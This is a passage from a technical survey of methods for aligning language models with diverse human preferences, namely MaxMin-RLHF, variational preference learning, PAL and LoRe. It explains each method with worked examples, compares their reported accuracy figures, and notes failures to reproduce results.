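| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so most of these shortfalls come from poorly estimated rewards. Sharing helps most when the minority is tiny. In mathematics, fully separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because there was then enough minority data to learn what set that group apart.

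Cost is another complaint. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, argue that max-min training is expensive, since it needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and unstable, since the goals pull against each other. Their alternative trains a separate policy $\pi_k$ for each goal with DPO and merges the finished policies:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_{k}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

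A short search finds the weights $\lambda_k$ that solve a max-min problem, with no further reinforcement learning, but the merged system has to keep all the policies in memory.

They compared the methods on three goals, helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and reported each policy's worst win rate against the starting model. With a weak penalty for drifting from that model, the worst win rate was 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF and 46.3% for MPO. With a stronger penalty, it was 46.1% and 53.1%. Averaging the separately trained models with equal weights gave 44.8% and 50.0%, so MaxMin-RLHF came last of the three on the quantity it is supposed to maximize. The comparison used goals rather than groups of people, and language models did the judging, but the results suggest that a method can have a max-min objective and still fail to achieve it.

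The original training loop can also shift abruptly between groups, because each update optimizes only for the group that is currently worst off. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) give each group a weight and raise it gradually while that group does badly. They prove that this procedure converges for simple policies. They also acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group may lower average performance, and suggest a parameter to balance the two.

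Identifying the worst-off group also takes data. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the number of extra comparisons sufficient to identify it grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the groups, so halving the gap multiplies that number by 16. They measure the gap by how evenly each group's preferences are spread over the possible answers. That measure depends only on differences between rewards, and those differences can't show which group is worst off.

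### An added constant changes the answer

Suppose each group's reward model has learned that group's true values in the three-answer example. A gives the groups 3 and 0, B gives them 2 and 2, and C gives them 1 and 10. The lowest values are 0, 2 and 1, so the max-min rule selects B. A policy that can answer at random can do a little better by giving A 75% of the time and C 25%, which averages 2.5 for each group.

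Now add 3 to all the minority's rewards. Every gap between two answers stays the same, so the model predicts exactly the same choices. But the lowest values become 3, 2 and 1, and the rule selects A, with or without randomizing. Subtracting 3 instead makes it select C:

| Added to the minority's rewards | Lowest reward from A | From B | From C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | C |
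| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| +3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |

More comparisons would not determine the constant, because fitting the reward models and sorting the annotators both depend only on differences between rewards. The constant matters when a rule compares one group's reward with another's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that any collection of reward models has this problem. Each model can have its own constant for every prompt, which makes a minimum or median across models "meaningless". In MaxMin-RLHF, averaging over prompts reduces these constants to one number per group. If that number is low enough for one group, the training loop maximizes that group's reward at every step and ignores the others.

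A weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids the problem because each constant then adds the same amount to every answer. Under standard conditions, no other kind of rule avoids it, so a developer who wants max-min has to set the constants in some other way.

One option is normalization, which puts all the reward models on a common scale by a formula. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each comparison toward a sum of zero. In the example, with all pairs equally frequent, this sets each group's average reward to zero. *DARC* (2026) uses z-scores, which subtract the average over the candidate answers and then divide by the standard deviation. In MPO, Wang and colleagues subtract $\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\tau}]$, which is the most a group could obtain from a policy of its own, after the penalty for drifting. All of these are reasonable,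 and they disagree:

| Normalization | Majority's A, B, C | Minority's A, B, C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward set to zero | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 10 | B |
| Average set to zero | 1, 0, −1 | −4, −2, 6 | C |
| z-scores | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | −0.93, −0.46, 1.39 | B |
| MPO, with $\tau = 1$ and equally likely answers | 0.69, −0.31, −1.31 | −8.90, −6.90, 1.10 | C |

Under the MPO formula, the minority looks badly off unless it gets C, because it could get a high reward from a policy of its own. The result also depends on which answers are candidates. Suppose a fourth answer is worth 1 to the majority and −5 to the minority. Neither group ranks it first, but if the developer sets each group's lowest reward to zero, adding it raises the minority's other rewards by 5 and changes the winner from B to A.

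A developer could also measure each group's gain relative to a fixed reference answer, such as the one the system gives today. In the example, the reference always wins, because no answer is better than another for both groups and any change therefore leaves one of them below zero. This is defensible if one thinks nobody should lose by a change, but it gives great power to whoever chose the reference.

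The other option is to use outside information. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ratings of single answers, such as ratings for toxicity or factual accuracy, leave no free constant. People could also say whether an answer is acceptable, or rate it from 1 to 10. The developer must then assume that a 7 means the same thing in both groups, but that assumption is easier to discuss than a constant hidden in a reward model. Some questions have better measures than ratings. In the college-admissions example, the developer could compare how much money students stand to lose if they never hear about the Pell Grant.

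Ramesh and colleagues avoid the constants by defining the worst-off group as the one whose comparisons the policy fits worst. They minimize the largest DPO loss of any group, and the constants cancel because DPO losses contain only differences between rewards. Their prompts also include the group's identity, so the policy can answer each group differently. Without that label, the method would leave the starting model unchanged in the three-answer example, because the two groups rank the answers in opposite orders and any shift that lowers one group's loss raises the other's by more.

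### The case for helping the worst-off

Despite these difficulties, there is a serious moral argument for the max-min rule. Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from the egalitarian tradition in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of a similar principle. He argued that people who didn't know what position in society they would occupy would want the worst position to be as good as possible. Rawls applied this principle to goods such as income and liberties, which are easier to compare across people than satisfaction is.

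*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) points out that maximizing total benefit can concentrate harm on a few people with a lot at stake. Max-min guards against this because small gains for many people can never outweigh a large loss for the worst-off group. If the admissions company measured loss correctly and treated low-income students as a group, their small number would not count against them.

Because the max-min rule doesn't depend on group size, it is also useful when a developer has recruited the wrong mix of annotators. Given accurate rewards, it selects the same answer whether the minority is 20% of annotators or 2%, whereas a single reward model's ranking can change with the proportions. A developer who uses max-min has also stated a principle that others can dispute, which a developer who pools the data has not.

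The rule's weakness is that it gives no weight to anyone above the minimum, so it would lower 99% of people from 10 to 2 to raise the rest from 1 to 1.1. Milder versions exist. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a family of welfare functions to decide whose feedback to collect. As the family's parameter becomes more negative, the result moves toward max-min. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead sets a floor for each person and maximizes a weighted total above it. The floor can be what the person would get from a random model, or a limit on how much of their best possible outcome they may lose. It can also be the max-min value itself, which prevents a developer from choosing an outcome that could be improved for some people without making others worse off. These versions still need a zero point or a common scale, which somebody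 has to choose because comparisons don't provide one.

### Who counts as a group

The max-min rule protects groups, and the developer decides how many groups there are. In the Tulu2-7B experiments, the right number was two because the researchers had created two groups, but with real annotators the number isn't given in advance.

Within each group, the method is ordinary RLHF. The group's reward model pools its members' choices, so the Borda theorem applies again and a minority inside the group can be outvoted every time. If the developer asks for two groups in the three-answer example but people also differ in some other way, such as a taste for long answers, the procedure may split them by that taste and leave the original minority inside a larger group. The procedure selects the division that best explains the comparisons, and a mild taste that affects thousands of choices can explain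 more of them than a serious need that affects a few.

Using many groups has the opposite risk, because smaller groups have noisier reward models. A few careless annotators could form a group that seems impossible to please, and training would keep optimizing for that group. If the rewards were exact, splitting a group into identical halves would be harmless, since the lowest reward would stay the same. With one group per person, the policy would follow whoever appears least satisfied. The number of groups in effect determines how many people must share a view before the max-min rule protects it.

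The data may not reveal the right groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that choices between two answers are sometimes not enough to separate hidden groups, and that richer feedback, such as comparisons of three answers, may be necessary. When a choice is forced, an annotator who is indifferent still has to pick an answer, and the sorting procedure will treat that pick as a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences between people or views that a choice between two options hides.

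Using known categories as groups removes the need to sort people into groups, but still pools the preferences within each one. Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country as a group. It improved results for the worst-served countries. For every question, they used a country's most popular option as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one. If 55% of Egyptians chose one option and 45% chose another, the second would never appear in the training data as Egypt's preferred answer and might appear as its rejected one.

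## Variational preference learning: a reward inferred for each user

MaxMin-RLHF needs a fixed number of groups and pools the people within each one. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that instead infers a reward function for each user from a handful of that user's comparisons. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but doesn't need demographic details or group labels.

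### A hidden vector for each user

The method trains an encoder and a reward model together. The encoder takes several comparisons by one user and returns a probability distribution over a hidden vector $z$, a list of numbers that summarizes the user's tastes. The reward model then scores an answer given that vector, so $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y,z)$. During training, the numbers in $z$ come to represent whatever helps predict choices, without anyone deciding their meanings in advance.

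The encoder returns a distribution because a few comparisons leave a user's preferences uncertain. Someone who picks a short answer over a long one may like brevity or may agree with what the short answer says. More comparisons should narrow the distribution.

Ideally, training would maximize the probability of the recorded choices, averaged over all possible vectors. That average is too expensive to compute, so Poddar and colleagues use a standard substitute from variational inference, which gives the method its name:

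$$\max_{r,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+},z)-r(x,y^{-},z)\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is an annotator, $D_h$ is a set of that annotator's comparisons, and $q(z\mid D_h)$ is the encoder's output, a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on $D_h$. The $\log\sigma$ term is the Bradley–Terry log-probability of a recorded choice, except that both rewards depend on a vector $z$ drawn from $q$. This term is high when $z$ helps predict what the annotator chose.

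The KL term penalizes the encoder for moving away from $p(z)$, a prior shared by all users. This discourages the encoder from memorizing each annotator's quirks and keeps users' vectors in the region that the prior covers, which matters later for training the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight, and when it is 1, the expression is a lower bound on the ideal objective.

In the three-answer example, one comparison is enough to infer a user's full ranking, because anyone who picks A over B also prefers B to C. The reward model can rank A first under one vector and C first under another, so it can reproduce the 80-to-20 votes.

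To apply this to language models, Poddar and colleagues kept the encoder's input short by first using a pretrained language model to convert each prompt and answer into a list of numbers for the encoder. They also repeated each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other choices. They found this essential on larger datasets.

### One policy for many vectors

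The policy also takes the vector $z$ as an input. To train it, the developer repeatedly draws a $z$ from the prior and optimizes the policy for high reward under $r(x,y,z)$. Adding a new user then requires no retraining. The user answers a few comparison questions, the encoder turns the answers into a distribution over $z$, and the policy responds according to a vector drawn from that distribution.

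If this worked perfectly in the three-answer example, everyone would get their favorite answer, A for the large group and C for the small group. The average value would be 4.4, compared with 2.8 for the best single answer.

### Choosing what to ask

Some questions reveal much more than others. Asking whether someone prefers B to an answer that everybody hates reveals nothing about which group they belong to. Poddar and colleagues therefore choose the set of questions $Q$ whose answers $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ carry the most information about the hidden vector:

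$$\max_{Q}\; I(z;\,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n \mid Q)$$

$I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which learning the answers should reduce uncertainty about $z$. The developer samples many candidate sets of questions from the existing data. For each set, the encoder processes every possible pattern of answers, from 4 patterns for two questions to 256 for eight. The developer then chooses the set with the greatest expected gain. To simplify the calculation, Poddar and colleagues treat all patterns as equally likely, although in the three-answer example 80% of people would give the same pattern.

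The calculation doesn't depend on who the new user is, so the developer does it once and asks everyone the same questions. In a test with simulated robots, the chosen questions led to the same performance as twice as many randomly selected ones. Poddar and colleagues suggest the technique could also work for language models, but they didn't test it on them.

A difference between users can affect the output only if some question reveals it. Suppose the college-admissions company asks new students only about tone and length. A low-income student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant would get the same vector as a wealthy student with the same preferences for both. So whoever writes the questions helps determine whose needs the system can detect.

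### Simulated robots

Poddar and colleagues tested the full procedure, including the policy, on simulated robots with simulated users. In a maze, different users wanted an agent to go to different places. The pooled reward model averaged their goals, and the policy trained on it pursued a wrong goal. Distributional preference learning, which doesn't distinguish between users, did no better. An agent using the inferred vector reached the right place about as reliably as one given the user's true goal.

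The other tasks had the same structure. A robot arm had to put a box in one of two spots, and the rival methods in effect picked one at random. In a simulated home, five users ranked five places for a bowl. Most ranked the desk first, so the pooled model favored the desk for everyone, while the new method recovered all five rankings. It also kept a clear lead with 100 users. In a kitchen, some users sorted objects by material and others by function. Accuracy in this task depended on the number of questions, because both kinds of users would put some objects in the same place.

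These are simple cases, with few possible outcomes and users who differ in one obvious way. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that training broke down on two other simulated tasks, one with a humanoid robot and one in a kitchen, when the encoder began to output invalid numbers. The paper's own methods also adapted better to users absent from the training data.

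### Language tests with constructed users

In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues tested only the reward model and did not train a policy. They also had no human participants. Their simplest dataset, Pets, has two simulated users who both like birds most and rabbits least but disagree about cats and dogs.

The harder tests use UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Each simulated user cares about one of these qualities and always prefers the answer with the higher rating for it. One version has two users, who care about helpfulness and honesty, and another has four, one for each quality. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly:

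| Reward model | Pets, cats against dogs | Pets, all pairs | UltraFeedback, two users | UltraFeedback, four users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, GPT-2 | 63.27 | 94.92 | 49.84 | 53.48 |
| Distributional, GPT-2 | 70.62 | 95.00 | 49.57 | 52.92 |
| Variational, GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 74.75 | 61.49 |

With Llama 2, a larger model, the two-user figures were 47.17%, 49.51% and 76.41%.

The two-user result looks dramatic partly because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the two users disagreed. If both users label every pair, a model that doesn't know who is choosing must be right about one of them and wrong about the other, so it scores 50%. The result shows that the encoder can tell the two users apart, but not how much a typical population would gain. Pets has the opposite problem, because a high average can hide the failure that matters here. The pooled model gets 95% of all pairs right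 but does poorly on the only question that divides the users.

In the four-user test, which is more realistic because some users agree on some pairs, the gain falls from 25 points to 8. The test users are still of the same four types as the training users, and they answer questions from a fixed pool, as in a survey. Poddar and colleagues list the fixed pool as an assumption they would like to relax.

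In the UltraFeedback tests, the researchers set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty. The encoder's distribution can then shrink to a point, so these results are better evidence for inferring a vector than for the variational part of the method.

The method still beat its rivals when the researchers reversed a quarter of a user's answers, and longer lists of answers made it more robust. When they reversed half, which left the answers with no information, it did about as well as the pooled model. On data from a single type of user, it scored 77.16% against the pooled model's 77.04%, so inferring a reward for each user did no harm when there was nothing to personalize.

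### Later tests

Later researchers have found the method harder to get working. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retested it with Llama 3 models and found "posterior collapse", in which the encoder returned the same distribution for every user and the reward model stopped using it. Collapse is an easy way to satisfy the objective because the penalty falls to zero when every user's distribution equals the prior, and the reward model can still predict many choices from the text of the answers.

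With four user types, collapse occurred at all three values of $\beta$ they tried, which were tiny but positive, whereas the original experiments used zero. Accuracy was about 57%, the same as the pooled model's, and it stayed there when they reversed a quarter of the preference labels. With two types, some settings avoided collapse, but accuracy was still within 0.2 points of the pooled model's. Their pooled model scored about 62% on the two-type data, which would be impossible if the two users disagreed about every pair and counted equally. Their version was presumably less divided than the original, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

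To fix this, Kim and Kim pair each user with an imaginary opposite who makes the reverse of every choice. They train the encoder to give the opposite a vector with the sign of the mean reversed and the same variance, which an encoder that returns one nonzero vector for everybody can't do. Combined with a more flexible distribution and a reward model that adjusts how much it relies on the vector, this training raised accuracy with four types to about 62%.

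Tests closer to real users give a mixed picture. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used choices by real people from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used pairs of answers that a language model had written to meet or to violate one user's criteria. Accuracy is again in percent:

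| Test | Pooled model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena, 3B model | 69.01 | 56.69 |
| Same, 8B model | 68.31 | 54.93 |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM, 3B model | 61.66 | 58.26 |
| Same, 8B model | 64.29 | 58.23 |
| Ma and colleagues, arts and entertainment | 59.32 | 58.27 |
| Same, lifestyle | 57.53 | 67.31 |
| Same, society and culture | 60.89 | 67.01 |

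On real choices, the personalized model did worse than the pooled model every time, but the pooled model could learn from the full datasets. The personalized methods used a filtered benchmark with only 23 Chatbot Arena users and 280 PRISM users for training, and the median Chatbot Arena user had supplied just seven comparisons. The result shows that a developer with a lot of pooled data and a little data per person may do better by pooling, but it doesn't show that personal information is useless.

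There is also reason for some caution about the gains in the last two rows. Ma and colleagues had only one question per user, so they had to adapt the method. Human raters also found the answers that met a user's criteria somewhat more helpful in general, so any model that recognizes good answers has an advantage. Several ordinary reward models with no information about the user scored higher than the variational one on all three subjects.

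The benefit of personalizing a reward model depends largely on how much people disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods, including variational preference learning. Nearly all performed alike on summaries of Reddit posts judged by five real annotators. Each annotator agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of the pairs, so there was little to personalize. On data with stronger disagreement, training a separate reward model for each person worked better than variational preference learning. The researchers credit the latter with adapting to new users, but not with protecting users who hold minority views.

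The amount of data per user matters too. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) found that its version of the method did very well on personal questions. One reason it suggests is that the encoder could draw on 16 comparisons per user, while rival methods used two or four.

Two of the original researchers have since helped to develop an alternative that replaces the vector with text. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, train a language model to write a short summary of each user, and reward it when the summary helps to predict that user's choices. They argue that compressing text into a vector can lose information. Their method can also learn from ordinary past conversations, while the vector method requires labelled comparisons. Users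 can also read and correct their own summaries, which they can't do with a vector of 512 numbers.

### Putting users on one scale

Training one policy for many users creates a problem that doesn't arise with a single reward, because comparisons don't put different users' rewards on a common scale. If a user always prefers A to B, a gap of 100 between their rewards fits the data at least as well as a gap of 5. Poddar and colleagues found that different vectors led to rewards of vastly different sizes. A shared policy would then learn mainly from the users with the largest rewards, and could serve the others badly even though nobody intended to favor anyone.

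They fix this by replacing each reward with a win probability, the chance that this user would prefer the answer to another one drawn from a comparison set:

$$s(y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y,z)-r(y',z)\big)\big]$$

The win probability always lies between 0 and 1. In the maze, where the agent's positions were compared instead of answers, using win probabilities gave better policies than using raw rewards. Dividing each user's rewards by their average worked very badly. Dividing by the largest reward worked acceptably, and in the box-placing task it did about as well as using win probabilities.

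Once every user's scores lie between 0 and 1, it is tempting to average them to find the best answer for everyone. But averaging win probabilities over users gives each answer's Borda count. In the three-answer example, comparing each answer with the other two gives:

| Answer | Score for the 80% | Score for the 20% | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
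| C | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

After conversion, the inferred personal rewards produce the same ranking as the pooled model. A is worth 3 to the large group and C is worth 10 to the small group, but the conversion changes both values to 1 because each option is its group's favorite. This puts everyone's scores in the same range without measuring how much each person has at stake.

Variational preference learning never averages scores across users, so none of this is a flaw in the method itself. Poddar and colleagues say they aim to specialize to each user, not to reconcile users with one another. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likewise groups the method with those that adapt a policy to one person, rather than with those that produce a compromise among users.

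The system must still choose between people's preferences whenever it can't give them separate answers. This happens, for example, when a new user needs a response before answering any questions. In the three-answer example, the developer could draw a vector at random, which would produce A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time if the prior matched the population, whereas using the averaged scores would produce A every time. Poddar and colleagues also suggest letting the system's designer list topics on which the model should not adapt to users, partly to stop it from flattering them or going along with harmful aims. The designer then has to pick one answer for everybody on those topics.

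## PAL and LoRe: personal rewards built from shared parts

PAL and LoRe learn a few reward components that all users share, and they give each user a short list of weights that set how much each component counts. To add a new user, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only that user's weights. Neither method uses the encoder that variational preference learning relies on to turn a user's choices into a vector.

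### Why users share components

Users supply too little data to fit a separate reward model to each one. LoRe starts from an existing reward model that turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers. Even the simplest reward, a weighted sum of those numbers, has 4,096 weights to fit, and in one of LoRe's tests the average user had supplied fewer than four comparisons. Many different sets of weights would fit so few comparisons perfectly but predict the user's next choice badly.

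Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, work out how much sharing helps. Separate rewards for $N$ users, each a weighted sum of $d$ features, require $Nd$ parameters. If the users share $K$ components, the rewards require only $dK + NK$. For 643 users, 4,096 features and five components, this reduces the total from about 2.6 million to 24,000. Everyone's comparisons help fit the shared components, and each user's own comparisons only have to determine five weights.

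These methods learn the wrong reward for a person whose taste isn't a mixture of the shared components, however many comparisons that person makes. Adding components reduces this kind of error, which statisticians call bias, but increases variance, the error from having too little data. With a single component, the method reduces to the pooled reward model. Park and colleagues prove a bound with a similar tradeoff for a related method that sorts users into clusters, where one error term rises with the number of clusters and another falls.

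### Ideal points and weighted sums

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Answers are points in a space, each user has an ideal point, and users prefer the answers that lie closer to it. PAL makes each ideal point $a_i$ a mixture of $K$ shared prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$:

$$r_i(x,y) = -\,\big\|f(x,y)-f(a_i)\big\|^2, \qquad a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k$$

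All users share the function $f$, a small neural network that determines which answers count as similar. The weights $w_{ik}$ are non-negative and sum to one, so a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point on the line between two prototypes, nearer to the first.

PAL's second version lets the ideal depend on the prompt and replaces distance with an inner product, $\langle f(y), \sum_k w_{ik}\,g_k(x)\rangle$. This equals $\sum_k w_{ik}\,\langle f(y), g_k(x)\rangle$, a weighted sum of $K$ shared rewards. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, take that weighted sum as their whole model:

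$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,R_k(x,y), \qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}=1$$

The idea comes from collaborative ranking, which fills in one person's missing preferences from the patterns in other people's. Training fits the components $R_k$ and all the weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\min_{R,\,w}\;\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} -\log\sigma\big(r_i(x_j,y_j^{+})-r_i(x_j,y_j^{-})\big)$$

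Here $n_i$ is the number of comparisons from user $i$. For a new user, the developer minimizes the same loss on that user's comparisons, changing only the weights.

### Fitting one user's weights

Suppose training on the three-answer population produces two components equal to the groups' true values. $R_1$ gives A, B and C rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and $R_2$ gives them 0, 2 and 10. If a new user has weight $w$ on the first component and $1-w$ on the second, the user's rewards are $3w$ for A, 2 for B and $10-9w$ for C.

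The user first picks A over B. The model gives this choice a probability of $\sigma(3w-2)$, which rises with $w$, so the best fit is $w=1$ and the system treats the user as a full member of the large group. Next the user picks C over A. The loss is now

$$-\log\sigma(3w-2)-\log\sigma(10-12w)$$

which is lowest at about $w=0.67$. The rewards become 2.01, 2 and 3.97, and the recommended answer changes from A to C. With so few comparisons, each one can move the weights a long way. The fitted ranking (C, then A, then B) also belongs to neither group, so two components can describe people whom a method with two fixed groups would have to misplace.

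Rewards built from shared parts can't describe every user. B beats A only if $w$ is below 2/3, and beats C only if $w$ is above 8/9, so no value of $w$ makes B the favorite. If a user picks B over both, the best fit is $w=1$ and the system recommends A, which the user has just rejected. Repeating the same two comparisons would not change the fit. An ideal-point model could handle this user if it placed B between A and C, but there are other preferences it can't represent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not work for new users whose preferences fall outside the mixtures its prototypes can form.

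### Accuracy on new users

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts, in which a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones. A split over length is about the easiest kind of disagreement to learn. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of their choices, close to the 92.8% it reached for users in the training data. A personalized form of DPO did nearly as well on the training users but scored only about 55% on new ones.

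On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images, PAL reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the previous best model. But PAL could beat that model even with a single prototype, and so without personalization. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way such datasets are made, with annotators following strict written criteria that lead them to agree.

They also prove that, for a simplified version of PAL, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes rather than the number of features $D$. The guarantee requires on the order of $D^2$ users, or about 17 million for 4,096 features, although the method worked with far fewer in their experiments.

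Bose and colleagues ran three sets of tests. The last three columns give the percentage of new users' choices that each model predicted:

| Data | Labels per training user | Labels per new user | Pooled | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 45 | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Reddit TL;DR, real annotators | 100 | 50 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Same, more training labels | 150 | 50 | 64.3 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
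| PRISM | 3.8 | 3.9 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

The PersonalLLM users are simulations. Each one is a random weighting of ten existing reward models, which is exactly what LoRe assumes people to be. The PRISM result is more impressive, since it shows a gain of ten points from about four comparisons per real person. Two later groups, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, and Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, could not reproduce it:

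| Accuracy on new PRISM users | Pooled | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 59.0 | 71.0 |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| Rezk and colleagues | 64.5 | 62.5 | 56.5 |

The three groups split the data differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The pooled model scores higher in both later rows. A variant of LoRe that alternates between fitting components and fitting weights raised the last figure to 60.3, still below the pooled model. Rezk and colleagues attribute such reversals to released code that doesn't reproduce published results, and to earlier papers that left out non-personal baselines or chose datasets that can't be compared. Cai and colleagues did find an advantage for LoRe of less than one point on Reddit TL;DR.

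### How different users must be

A model can learn shared components only from people who weight them differently. If every training user belonged to the large group in the three-answer example, all their weight would be on $R_1$, and $R_2$ could take any values without affecting the fit.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this into an exact condition. Together, the users' weights must cover every direction in which an error about the components could change some user's best answer. A full-rank matrix $\mathbb{E}_i[w_i w_i^{\top}]$ is sufficient, meaning that there are as many independent patterns of weights as components. If the weights cover all these directions, a system that always acts on its current estimates loses only a bounded total amount of reward through wrong recommendations, however long it runs. Otherwise, every learner in a broad class has a worst case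 in which the loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The theorem assumes that people's rewards are weighted sums of shared components and that each user's best answer leads by a minimum margin. We can also conclude little from it about small minorities. In the three-answer example, the matrix has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal. With a 1% minority, those entries would be 0.99 and 0.01. The matrix would still have full rank, but all the evidence about $R_2$ would come from one person in a hundred. Park and colleagues prove a guarantee that excludes this case, because it assumes that users are spread fairly evenly over the components. In Kang's simulation, most of the loss came early in a run of 400,000 comparisons, but only ten users made those comparisons.

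Developers can also train components to be more distinct. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that mix components according to the prompt, and found that ordinary training produced components that behaved much alike. They added penalties that push the components to specialize and to differ from one another. Adapting the resulting model to 50 examples of new preferences raised its accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the same design without the penalties. On a separate dataset, the penalties lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

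### From better rewards to better answers

All these accuracy figures measure how well a reward model chooses between existing answers, but a user wants a good new answer. Researchers rarely test the quality of new answers because, as Bose and colleagues explain, the people who labelled an old dataset aren't available to judge them.

Rezk and colleagues avoided the problem by using text that the users had written themselves. Their dataset, Pref-LaMP, pairs researchers' abstracts with the titles those researchers chose. For each new user, a personal reward model learns from about 49 comparisons between a real title and the title of a similar paper. The reward model then steers a language model that writes a title, which is scored by its word overlap with the real one.

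To steer the model, they used reward-guided decoding. At each step, the language model $\pi$ proposes its most probable next words or word fragments, and the system picks the one with the highest $\log\pi + \lambda r_i$, where $\lambda$ sets the influence of the user's reward. This avoids training a separate policy for each user, which they consider unaffordable at scale. PAL, as they implemented it, could not be used this way. They also tried simply placing eight of the user's earlier comparisons in the prompt. For a language model with seven billion parameters, the results were:

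| Method | Reward accuracy, % | Word overlap with real titles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0 | 41.1 |
| Variational preference learning | 43.6 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

LoRe and the pooled model produced equally good titles even though their reward accuracy differed by 19 points. The version of LoRe that matched the pooled model's accuracy produced worse titles. Across all methods, the rank correlation between reward accuracy and title quality was slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.15 depending on the language model's size. For models with three billion parameters or more, putting examples in the prompt worked better than every reward-based method.

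The researchers also measured how accurately the combined score used for decoding ranks existing answers. On Reddit TL;DR, this accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 with reward accuracy. LoRe ranked about 81% of pairs correctly on this dataset, compared with 62% to 65% for the language model alone, so its failure on the other data is not a general failure to steer.

The title results have several limitations. The pooled model's 85% suggests that a reward model can usually pick the real title without knowing the author, so the comparisons may contain little personal taste. Word overlap is a crude measure of whether an author would like a title. Guided decoding also applies the reward to unfinished text, and full training on a personal reward might work better. The finding is still awkward for this line of research, because papers usually compare their methods by reward accuracy.

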